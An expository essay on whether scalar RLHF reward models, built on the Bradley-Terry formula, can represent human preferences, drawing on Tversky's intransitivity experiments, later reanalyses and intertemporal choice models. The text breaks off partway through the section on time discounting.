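# Can human preferences be represented by a single score? Choice experiments and reward models

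## What a scalar reward model assumes about the people it learns from

A reward model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and returns a number. Companies use reward models to train the language models behind chatbots. The number stands in for human judgement, so the more people would like an answer, the higher it should score. The network learns to score answers by predicting the choices of raters, who are people paid or asked to compare answers to the same prompt. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

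The usual reward model is scalar, meaning that it gives each answer one number, which doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. In economics, a utility is a number assigned to an option so that preferred options have higher numbers. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, treats the utility of choice theory and the reward of machine learning as the same thing. An old dispute over whether utilities can describe people's choices therefore applies to reward models too. Psychologists and economists have tested this for decades, and some of their experiments produced choices that appear to fit no utility. How much these results matter for reward models depends on exactly what a score assumes.

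### How comparisons become a score

Training starts with a prompt and two or more answers, usually written by a language model. Raters then judge which answer is better, in a format that varies between projects. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF, raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale without ties, while the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena allowed ties. Almost everyone then reduces the judgement to two labels, chosen and rejected. Meta kept the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, after finding that it helped less as scale increased.

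OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that each prompt came with four to nine answers to rank, and that each ranking supplied one comparison for every pair of answers, or 6 to 36 in total. Because a ranking puts the answers in a single order, a rater cannot report that A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, even if three separate questions would have drawn those replies. This excludes such cycles from one rater's judgement of one prompt before any statistical analysis begins.

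The reward model itself is a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts scores into predictions:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

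The function σ is the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison the program computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and adjusts the network to bring the average down. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by three points the cost falls to 0.05, and if it trails by three points the cost is 3.05, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the exercise as logistic regression on differences in reward. One consequence is that the scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction,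 so a score of 4 tells nobody whether an answer is good, only how it should fare against other answers to the same prompt.

The last stage uses the score as a target. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, the ideal end point is a new model π in which

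π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the price of drifting. The size of the gaps between scores matters a great deal in this expression. Take two answers that the original model was equally likely to give, with scores ln 3 (about 1.1) apart. At β = 1 the new model should give the better one three times as often. At β = 0.1 it should give it about 59,000 times as often. Getting the answers into the right order is not enough.

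Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry formula. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe converting pairwise preferences into single scores as an approximation that discards information about how answers relate to one another. They note that direct preference optimisation still makes this approximation.

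### Two comparisons fix a third

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, and B over a third answer, C, 75% of the time. Those are odds of 3 to 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula reproduces if the scores differ by ln 3. A's score is then ln 3 above B's, and B's is ln 3 above C's, so A's is 2 ln 3, or ln 9, above C's. That difference gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model must predict that raters choose A over C 90% of the time, whether or not any rater has compared the two.

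If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, the target of training is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The closest model is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. If each pair in the example is compared equally often, the best scores put A about 0.49 above B and B about 0.49 above C. The model then predicts 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each off by about 13 points.

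The predictions also depend on how often each pair appears in the dataset, because the model averages over the comparisons collected. If the dataset held eight comparisons of A with C for every one of A with B and every one of B with C, the same preferences would lead to predictions of 56% for A over B, 56% for B over C and 62% for A over C. A developer might never notice, because the scores still rank A above B above C, which matches the majority on every pair. A test that counts only how often the model picks the majority's favourite would show no error.

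### From an ordering to the product rule

Someone who asks whether preferences fit a score may have any of several conditions in mind, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The least demanding assumption is that the person's preferences form an ordering. If choices involve no randomness, a utility representing preferences over a finite or countable set of options exists exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options or call them equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For a finite set, we can construct the utility by giving each option one point for every option it is at least as good as. For an infinite list, the points have to shrink to keep every total finite, so an option gets 1/2 for being at least as good as the first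 option on the list, 1/4 for the second, and so on.

A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A must score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Ties can also cause a contradiction if they are taken to mean equal utility. A person may be unable to tell coffee with 7 grams of sugar from coffee with 8, or 8 from 9, and still prefer 9 grams to 7. Treating both ties as equal utility would give all three cups the same utility, which rules out that preference.

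When options vary continuously, even complete and transitive preferences may have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which works like alphabetical order. A shopper with such a preference might compare two drinks on purity and look at price only if their purity is exactly the same. A utility function would have to give each level of purity its own interval of numbers to represent differences in price, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, but there are uncountably many levels of purity and only countably many fractions, so no such function exists. This problem does not arise for written answers, because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet and the set of all possible answers is therefore countable. A rater who compares answers one attribute at a time, putting safety strictly before style,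 can still have a utility function.

Raters change their minds and disagree with one another, so the data consist of percentages. A reward model normally pools everyone's votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists the absence of individual annotator effects among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and says the model's assumptions are often violated in practice. For percentage data, the counterpart of an ordering is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if at least half the choices favour A over B, and at least half favour B over C, then at least half favour A over C. On a countable set, this condition holds exactly when some score gives the more popular answer in every pair the higher number and gives equal numbers to a pair that splits evenly. A cycle of majorities violates the condition, so no score can match the majority in every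 pair. Pooling votes can produce such a cycle even when each rater's preferences are consistent.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than the weak form. If at least half of choices favour A over B and at least half favour B over C, the share choosing A over C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. Suppose two answers are identical except that one corrects a spelling mistake in the other, and raters pick the corrected version 98% of the time. Suppose also that raters split evenly between the misspelt version and a rival answer that takes a different approach to the question. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires at least 98% of choices to favour the corrected version over the rival. A figure a little above 50% is more plausible, because correcting one spelling mistake is unlikely to settle a disagreement about substance. That figure would violate strong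 stochastic transitivity but not weak.

Any rule that converts the difference between two scores into a choice probability satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, provided its curve rises steadily and treats the two answers symmetrically. The curve need not be logistic, as it is in the Bradley-Terry model. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, a logistic curve predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. A normal curve predicts 91%, and a Cauchy curve, which approaches certainty much more slowly, predicts 85%. An observed figure of 85% would therefore refute the Bradley-Terry model, but a single score per answer could still explain the choices.

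The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than all of this. Pukdee and colleagues state the exact condition: each answer must have a positive number h such that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A) / h(B). The score is the logarithm of h. Multiply the odds around any three answers and the h's cancel, which gives a product rule for triples:

[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] × [P(B over C) / P(C over B)] × [P(C over A) / P(A over C)] = 1

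If 75% of people choose A over B, 75% choose B over C and 90% choose A over C, the product of the odds is 3 × 3 × 1/9, or 1. If only 60% choose A over C, the product is 6, which breaks the rule that it must equal 1. Unanimous choices also break the rule, because no finite gap between two scores produces infinite odds. The training loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Raheja and Pochhi report that direct preference optimisation tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic.

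With A over B and B over C both fixed at 75%, the conditions leave very different amounts of room for the remaining comparison:

| Condition | Share choosing A over C must be | Example of a share that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | 40% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 75% | 60% |
| Bradley-Terry product rule | exactly 90% | 85% |

### Valuing options and comparing attributes

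A single score can represent the preferences of a rater who cares about accuracy, tone, length and many other attributes, provided that they all combine into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists "no multi-dimensional preferences" as an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, which is too strong if taken literally. The attributes don't have to simply add up, because the network takes the whole prompt and the whole answer as input, so they may interact in any way within an answer. For example, length may help an accurate answer and hurt an inaccurate one, and a joke may be welcome in a wedding speech but out of place in a diagnosis.

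Each label records which answer the rater chose, but not how the rater weighed these trade-offs. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The network has to infer from many other pairs how much caution counted against brevity. That is a hard statistical problem, but it is compatible with a single score.

A scalar reward model assumes that an answer's value does not depend on the answer it is compared with. It gives answer A to prompt x a single score, r(x, A), regardless of the rival answer B. Suppose the lack of a warning in A bothers a rater only when B contains one. A is then worth less to that rater when B has a warning than when it doesn't, and a single score cannot represent both values.

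Research on choice describes two ways of deciding between options with several attributes. In alternative-based evaluation, people value each option on its own and then compare the values. Someone choosing between a flat at £900 a month, forty minutes from work, and another at £1,100, fifteen minutes away, might judge how good it would be to live in each and take the one that seems better. In attribute-based evaluation, people compare the options on each attribute and then weigh the differences. The same person might notice that the second flat costs £200 more a month but saves 25 minutes each way, and choose it because the time is worth more to them than the money. A scalar reward model has the alternative-based form.

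The two methods often lead to the same choice. They always do if every pound and every minute always counts the same, because subtracting one weighted sum from another gives the same result as weighting the differences. Such a person's choices between flats would not reveal which method they used. The methods can lead to different choices when the weight of a difference depends on its size. A person who ignores any gap in rent below £30 may overlook several small increases in a row and then balk at the total. The psychologist Amos Tversky used gambles to look for the cycles that this kind of comparison can produce. Raheja and Pochhi likewise explain cycles among raters by different attributes dominating different comparisons.

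Koyejo sets out an alternative-based account of the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has a fixed score, and a random disturbance raises or lowers its value each time a rater looks at it. The rater picks the answer with the higher value at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve exactly.

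Koyejo also points out that this account omits correlations between the disturbances, which a joint distribution can include. These correlations explain the example of the spelling mistake. Two nearly identical texts should have nearly identical disturbances, so the corrected version beats the misspelt one almost every time but still wins only slightly more than half the time against the rival. A person who values each answer separately can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity. The violation shows that a fixed score with a single curve is wrong, but not that anyone compared attributes.

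A good fit proves just as little about how people think. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly whenever the chosen answers come from one source and the rejected answers from another, drawn independently for each prompt. An answer's correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the first source and its probability under the second. Some developers build data in nearly this way. Lambert describes sampling one answer from a model told to write in lower case and another from a model without that instruction, then labelling the first as preferred. No human rates these answers, so a good fit to such data is not evidence about human preferences.

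Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that people compare attributes, that a particular formula fails to fit their choices, and that no score can fit them. People may compare attributes and still make choices that a utility fits perfectly, and one formula may fail while another kind of score succeeds. To show that no score can fit, an experimenter needs something like a reliable cycle of preferences, since noise alone can produce a handful of inconsistent answers.

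### Why developers use a score anyway

A scalar reward model can rank 16 candidate answers in 16 runs, while a model that reads answers two at a time needs 120 runs to cover every pair and may produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reinforcement learning algorithms also need a number to maximise, and a scalar reward model supplies one for any answer the language model writes.

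The usual theoretical justification for a scalar reward is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They proved that a person whose preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant common outcomes acts as if maximising the average of some utility. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert doubts that the theorem applies to raters, whose preferences drift as they work through a batch of examples and depend on how the screen displays the choices. In his lecture, he concludes that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF.

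Ranking answers requires only completeness and transitivity, so part of this objection concerns conditions that a ranking doesn't need. The objection applies more strongly to the last stage of training, which maximises an average score and so depends on the distances between scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, those distances measure how reliably raters choose one answer over another. If 98% of choices favour a corrected spelling, the gap in scores is 3.9. An improvement in substance that wins only two thirds of the time gets a gap of 0.7, even if the people who notice it care far more about it than about the spelling.

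Defenders of the score treat it as an approximation, not a description of a mind. Lambert, despite his doubts, calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. Zhao calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. A local approximation applies only to the kinds of answers that raters compared. Optimisation pushes the language model towards any answers that score highly, including ones unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model is extrapolating. The penalty for drifting exists partly to keep the language model close to the kinds of answers that raters compared.

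## Tversky's gambles: when comparing attributes produces cycles

By the late 1960s, several experimenters had looked for cycles in people's preferences, but none had found a significant one. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) thought such searches were unlikely to succeed without a theory of where cycles should appear. So he started with a decision rule that leads to cycles and designed his options around it.

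Tversky called the rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone who follows it chooses by the more important attribute if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise by the other attribute. For example, an employer might hire the candidate with the higher IQ if the gap is more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. IQ tests are imprecise, so this seems a sensible way to hire.

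### Five gambles

Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, each offering a chance of winning some money and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Participants could easily read a 25-cent difference in payoff, but a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning was hard to see.

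Suppose someone ignores differences in probability of up to 2/24. Gambles a and c differ by 2/24, so this person goes by the payoff and takes a. Gambles c and e also differ by 2/24, so the person takes c. But a and e differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so the person takes e. The result is a cycle: a over c, c over e, and e over a.

Tversky did not expect everyone to choose this way, so he screened 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session. To qualify, a student had to prefer the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also prefer e to a. Eight students qualified and came back for five weekly sessions. They saw all ten pairs four times a session, which gave 20 choices per pair for each student. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. After each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

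Six of the eight produced cycles, counting a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time. Participant 1's choices show the pattern clearly:

| Steps apart | Pairs | Share of choices for the higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 | a–c, b–d, c–e | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | a–d, b–e | 45%, 40% |
| 4 | a–e | 15% |

This participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model requires the product of those three odds to be 1, but it is about 20. No set of fixed scores can match all three majorities.

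Random choices should produce cycles in both directions about equally often, but every violation ran in the direction Tversky had predicted. One participant told Tversky afterwards that he chose the higher payoff when two gambles differed only a little and the higher probability when they differed a lot. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the participant said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

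The number of students who qualified depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the screening test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen qualified on the original set, 6 when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he cut the steps in payoff from 25 cents to 10 cents.

A second experiment used imaginary college applicants, described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Of 36 students, 15 passed a similar screening test. Tversky estimated from their choices how large a gap in intellectual ability each would overlook, then designed new applicants around that threshold. Cycles appeared in 31% of triples. The best-fitting model without majority cycles predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%.

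### When weighing differences amounts to a score

A lexicographic semiorder throws information away, since it gives small differences no weight at all. Tversky also studied a more general attribute-based rule, the additive difference rule, which can use everything. The person takes the difference between the options on each attribute, decides how much that difference counts, and adds up the results. In symbols, the person chooses x over y when

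φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0

Here uᵢ(x) is the subjective value of option x on attribute i, and the function φᵢ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. Larger differences give larger advantages, and x's advantage over y equals y's disadvantage against x. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which the function for probability stays at zero until the difference in probability passes the threshold.

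Now suppose that every φᵢ is linear, so that a difference of d on attribute i counts for tᵢ × d. The sum then splits into two parts:

[t₁u₁(x) + … + tₙuₙ(x)] − [t₁u₁(y) + … + tₙuₙ(y)]

The first bracket depends only on x and the second only on y, so each is the utility of one option. The person chooses the option with the higher utility, as in the earlier example of the two flats. So evidence that raters compare answers attribute by attribute would not show that a scalar reward model is wrong.

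The linearity applies to differences in subjective value, so subjective value itself can be a nonlinear function of an attribute such as rent. An extra £100 of rent may matter more at £900 a month than at £3,000, and a single score will still represent the person's preferences.

Tversky proved how far the functions φᵢ can depart from straight lines before cycles appear. The answer depends on the number of attributes:

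- With one attribute, the rule is always transitive.
- With two attributes, it is transitive exactly when φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t. The two functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of units.
- With three or more attributes, it is transitive exactly when every function is linear.

With two attributes, the functions applied to the differences can be curved without producing cycles. If x is better on one attribute and y on the other, the choice depends only on which difference is larger, and squaring both differences doesn't change that. But the two functions must have the same shape, and they don't in Tversky's gambles if a 25-cent difference in payoff counts but a 1/24 difference in probability doesn't.

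A third attribute removes this protection. Suppose a rater judges three answers on accuracy, clarity and warmth, and counts each difference as its square:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A beats B by 3 on accuracy, which counts for 9, and loses by 2 on each of the other two attributes, which together count for 8, so the rater chooses A. B beats C by 3 on clarity and loses by 2 on each of the others, so the rater chooses B, again by 9 to 8. C beats A by 4 on warmth, which counts for 16, and loses by 1 on each of the others, which together count for 2, so the rater chooses C. This completes the cycle, even though the rater counted all three attributes in every comparison.

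Written answers usually differ in more than two ways, so the strict condition applies to raters. If raters follow the additive difference rule with any curvature in the functions, the theorem guarantees a cycle among the possible options. The cycle need not appear among the answers a developer collects, and Tversky warned that it might be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions.

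### Errors and changing orderings

A person with consistent preferences can still produce cycles by making mistakes. Suppose someone prefers A to B to C but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on each pair. If we ask about each pair once, 9% of the sets of three answers will form a cycle. If we repeat each question many times, the majority of choices will follow the true ordering as long as each error rate is below half. But with only 20 repetitions, an observed rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

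Tversky found statistically significant cycles in five of his eight participants. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that his test used the wrong reference distribution, and in their reanalysis only one of the five still had significant cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's study over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

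Their own objection went further, because it would apply even with unlimited data. A person may order the same options differently on different occasions. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his supervisor a choice of two meeting places, and she always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre (A), on Wednesdays beside the library (B) and on Fridays beside the coffee shop (C). Her orderings by distance are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, although her preferences were not cyclic on any day.

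Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether some mixture of orderings could explain the choices. The idea is that each choice comes from one ordering, drawn at random from a fixed collection. Whenever the ordering puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C. If A is above B 75% of the time, and B above C 75% of the time, both must be true at least 50% of the time, so A must be above C at least 50% of the time. The general rule is the triangle inequality:

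P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The supervisor's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just satisfies the inequality. Another supervisor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time. The majority choices fit the ordering A-B-C, but the sum is 1.1, so no mixture of orderings could produce those figures. For up to five options, a mixture of strict orderings exists exactly when every triple satisfies the inequality. For five gambles, there are 20 inequalities.

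Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of the inequalities, but only Participant 3's violation was reported as statistically significant. That person chose d over e all 20 times and a over d 60% of the time, so any mixture of rankings would have to put a over e at least 60% of the time, but the person chose a over e only 25% of the time. Participant 1 broke six of the inequalities, but only by small amounts. For a, c and e, the sum was 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, just above the limit of 1. Testing all 20 inequalities together for Participant 1 gave a p-value of 0.34.

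The same researchers repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, without screening them. They raised the payoffs to match 2007 prices and added two sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as film rentals. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in every set. Of the 54 datasets, 23 satisfied all the inequalities and only two violated them significantly. Both violations came from the same student, and two or three would be expected by chance alone. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences.

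Passing this test shows that some mixture could have produced the choices, but that mixture may be strange. Participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time and e over a 85% of the time. In a mixture with those probabilities, both preferences must hold at least 55% of the time, which gives the ordering e-a-c. Even if we lower the figures to 65% and 80% to allow for sampling error, that ordering must still occur at least 45% of the time. But c lies between a and e in both payoff and probability, so it is hard to see why someone would so often prefer both extremes to the compromise.

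Even if a mixture of daily utilities plausibly explains the supervisor's choices, a fixed score cannot fit them. She has a utility on each day, but a Bradley-Terry model trained on the whole term's choices would give all three places the same score and predict 50% for every pair. A score could fit her choices if it also depended on the day. A scalar reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it cannot account for a change in the rater's circumstances unless one of them mentions it.

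### Looking at whole patterns of choices

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who had also retested Tversky's gambles, agreed that a cycle of majorities does not prove cyclic preferences. But he objected that passing the triangle inequality does not prove that preferences are transitive. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of a person who answers all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 the person reverses every choice. Every round contains a cycle, yet the sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which satisfies the inequality. The percentages are almost the same as those of the supervisor, who never had a cyclic preference.

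Percentages for separate pairs can't distinguish these two people, so Birnbaum wanted to analyse the pattern of choices within each round. That is no longer possible for Tversky's participants, because only their percentages survive in a usable form.

Birnbaum also disputed the p-values' assumption that each choice is an independent draw. He compared the 20 rounds of the Illinois experiment and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, choices were more similar between rounds close together in time than between rounds far apart. Independent draws from a fixed mixture should show no such trend, so the students' preferences seemed to drift.

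His alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person has one set of true preferences within a round, which may or may not contain a cycle, and makes independent errors when reporting them. The true preferences can change between rounds. To measure the errors, the experimenter asks about each pair twice in the same round. If e is the error rate, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), because they disagree only when exactly one is wrong. If they disagree 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%.

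Researchers can use the error rate to calculate how often errors alone should cause cycles. If someone who truly ranks A above B and B above C makes errors 10% of the time, a single set of answers will show the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A about 8% of the time. The same cycle will appear in both sets of answers less than 1% of the time. People who repeat a cycle much more often than that probably have cyclic preferences.

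Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already applied such a model to gambles based on Tversky's. In one version, 327 people chose between gambles with prizes 100 times larger than the originals. Birnbaum reports that, for every pair of gambles, the model fitted the repeated choices but the assumption of independent choices failed. Part of that failure reflects differences between people, since the analysis pooled them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences over the three gambles they examined in detail.

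So Birnbaum rejected the Illinois group's method but largely accepted their conclusion. He still suspected that a few of Tversky's participants had real cycles, and pointed to a possible case among the Illinois students. In 12 of the 20 rounds, Participant 4 chose the $28.00 gamble over $26.60, $26.60 over $25.20, and $25.20 over $23.80, but then chose $23.80 over $28.00. This student had passed the triangle inequality test, with a p-value of 0.09. If choices were independent and transitive, the probability of 12 or more such rounds would be 0.008. But there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, and the experiment had 18 participants, so one result like this could easily be chance.

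Birnbaum doubts that a lexicographic semiorder causes cycles, even when the cycles are real. In one of his tests, people chose between two gambles. The first paid either $4.25 or $3.25, and the second paid either $7.25 or $1.25. When both gambles had a 5% chance of paying the larger prize, 95% of people preferred the first. When that chance was 95%, only 7% did. A lexicographic semiorder cannot explain this reversal, because the two gambles had the same probability in each choice and the differences between their prizes never changed. The additive difference rule fails for the same reason if it treats the two prizes and the probability as separate attributes. In further tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few individuals whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder.

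He suggests that two nearly equal discs can look identical when people see them together. A person might combine each gamble's payoff and chance into an overall value, but use the same chance for both gambles whenever the discs looked the same. That could produce a cycle even if the person never weighed a difference in one attribute against a difference in the other.

### Later reanalyses

The most recent large reanalysis, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable to Tversky. It uses his data and four replications to compare a threshold rule with a simplified additive difference rule. In the simplified rule, the log-odds of choosing the higher payoff are a₀ + a₁d, where d is the number of steps between the gambles. If this expression changes sign between d = 1 and d = 4, the majority choices contain a cycle. Because a₀ gives the higher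 payoff the same advantage however close the gambles are, the rule does not weigh differences in proportion to their size, so Tversky's theorem does not guarantee that it is transitive.

For Participant 1, the best fit for the log-odds of choosing the higher payoff is 2.52 − 0.98d, where d is the number of steps between the gambles. This predicts that the participant will choose the higher payoff 82% of the time at one step, 64% at two, 40% at three and 20% at four. The actual averages were 81%, 65%, 43% and 15%. In Tversky's data, this gradual rule fit better than the threshold rule for five of the six participants with cycles. These people apparently did weigh small differences in probability, which agrees with Birnbaum's doubts about the lexicographic semiorder but not with his proposed illusion of identical discs.

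Ranyard and colleagues also repeated the significance tests with newer methods and found significant majority cycles in three of Tversky's eight participants, where Iverson and Falmagne had found one. The triangle inequality fitted two participants' choices poorly. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well rival models predicted the data while penalising flexible ones. These gave strong evidence against both conditions for three participants.

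Researchers still disagree about whether Tversky's result replicates. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, lists the Illinois experiment and two of Birnbaum's studies as failures to reproduce the pattern. Ranyard and colleagues cite five successful replications, counting a study as successful if some participants' choice percentages formed a majority cycle. Earlier Bayesian analyses of their four replications found strong evidence against transitive majorities for just over a fifth of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. Some of those participants, like Tversky's, had passed a screening test.

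These newer analyses still rely on percentages for separate pairs, so they leave Birnbaum's objection that choices are not independent unanswered. Answering it would require an experiment in which each person completes many rounds and sees every pair more than once per round. The evidence that some people make cyclic majority choices is better than it looked in 2011, but it comes from a minority of participants and from gambles designed to produce cycles.

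## Less money sooner or more money later: three rules and the choices that separate them

In Tversky's gambles, a higher payoff came with a lower chance of winning. Choices over time involve a similar trade-off, because a larger sum usually comes with a longer wait. In the standard experiment, people choose between a smaller-sooner option, such as $100 in 19 months, and a larger-later one, such as $118 in 22 months. Researchers have proposed exact formulas for this choice, some alternative-based and some attribute-based, so we can work out where their predictions differ and whether a single score could match the answers.

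In the formulas below, x₁ is the smaller sum and t₁ its delay, while x₂ is the larger sum and t₂ its delay.

### Discounting each sum by its own delay

In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed a model, now standard in economics, in which a delayed reward loses value at a constant rate. If a month's wait reduces the value by 2%, it does so whether the month starts today or in two years. Real choices often break this pattern. *Discounting by Intervals* (Scholten and Read, 2006) gives a typical example from an earlier experiment. Most people preferred 100 Dutch guilders now to 110 in four weeks, but preferred 110 guilders in 30 weeks to 100 in 26. The extra wait was four weeks in both cases, but it mattered more when it began immediately.

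The hyperbolic discounting model of Loewenstein and Prelec (1992), in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, allows for this. The value today of a sum x after a delay t is

V(x, t) = v(x) × d(t), where d(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)^(β/α)

Here v(x) is the subjective value of the sum when it arrives. The number β sets how fast value falls with delay, and α sets how much the fall slows as the delay grows. As α approaches zero, the formula approaches Samuelson's, which has a constant discount rate. *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2005) corrects several errors in the original paper and derives the formula more simply.

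Suppose a person values every dollar equally and has α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, with time in months. To them, the $100 in 19 months is worth 100 / 2.9², or $11.89, today, and the $118 in 22 months is worth 100 × 1.18 / 3.2², or $11.52, so they would take the $100. Both values are low because only a very impatient person would turn down an 18% return for waiting three more months.

The rule is alternative-based. The $118 is worth $11.52 whatever the other option is, so V is the kind of score that a scalar reward model assumes.

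The evidence that nearer intervals matter more is patchy. It comes mostly from experiments that described the wait as a delay, such as "in 1 year". Most experiments that gave calendar dates did not find the effect, as Scholten and Read note in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (2010).

### Comparing the delays with each other

Some results that look hyperbolic have another possible explanation. Suppose someone thinks that £100 in 1 month, £250 in 13 months and £400 in 25 months are equally good. If value is proportional to money, a one-year wait shrinks value to 40%, while a two-year wait shrinks it to 25%, equivalent to 50% each year. The second year may count for less because it is further away, or two years may count for less when people consider them together than when they consider each year separately. To find out, an experimenter has to ask about the second year on its own.

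Researchers call the second possibility subadditivity, which means that people discount less over a whole interval than over its parts combined. Superadditivity is the opposite. The hyperbolic model allows neither, because the discount factor from month 1 to month 13, multiplied by the factor from month 13 to month 25, always equals the factor from month 1 to month 25.

In 2006 Scholten and Read measured both effects with students at the London School of Economics. A computer offered each student two sums and adjusted one after every choice until the student was almost indifferent between them. The analysis covered 42 of the 53 students, leaving out those who refused even very generous offers to wait and those who demanded more for a short wait than for a longer wait that included it.

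On average, the students wanted £542 in week 2 to give up £500 in week 1, £530 in week 3 to give up £500 in week 2, and £532 in week 4 to give up £500 in week 3. Multiplying these three increases together turns £500 into £611, but the students wanted £679 when they considered the three weeks as a single wait. Over 17 weeks the effect reversed. At the average weekly rate for the three-week waits, they would have wanted about £1,985, but they wanted only £1,029.

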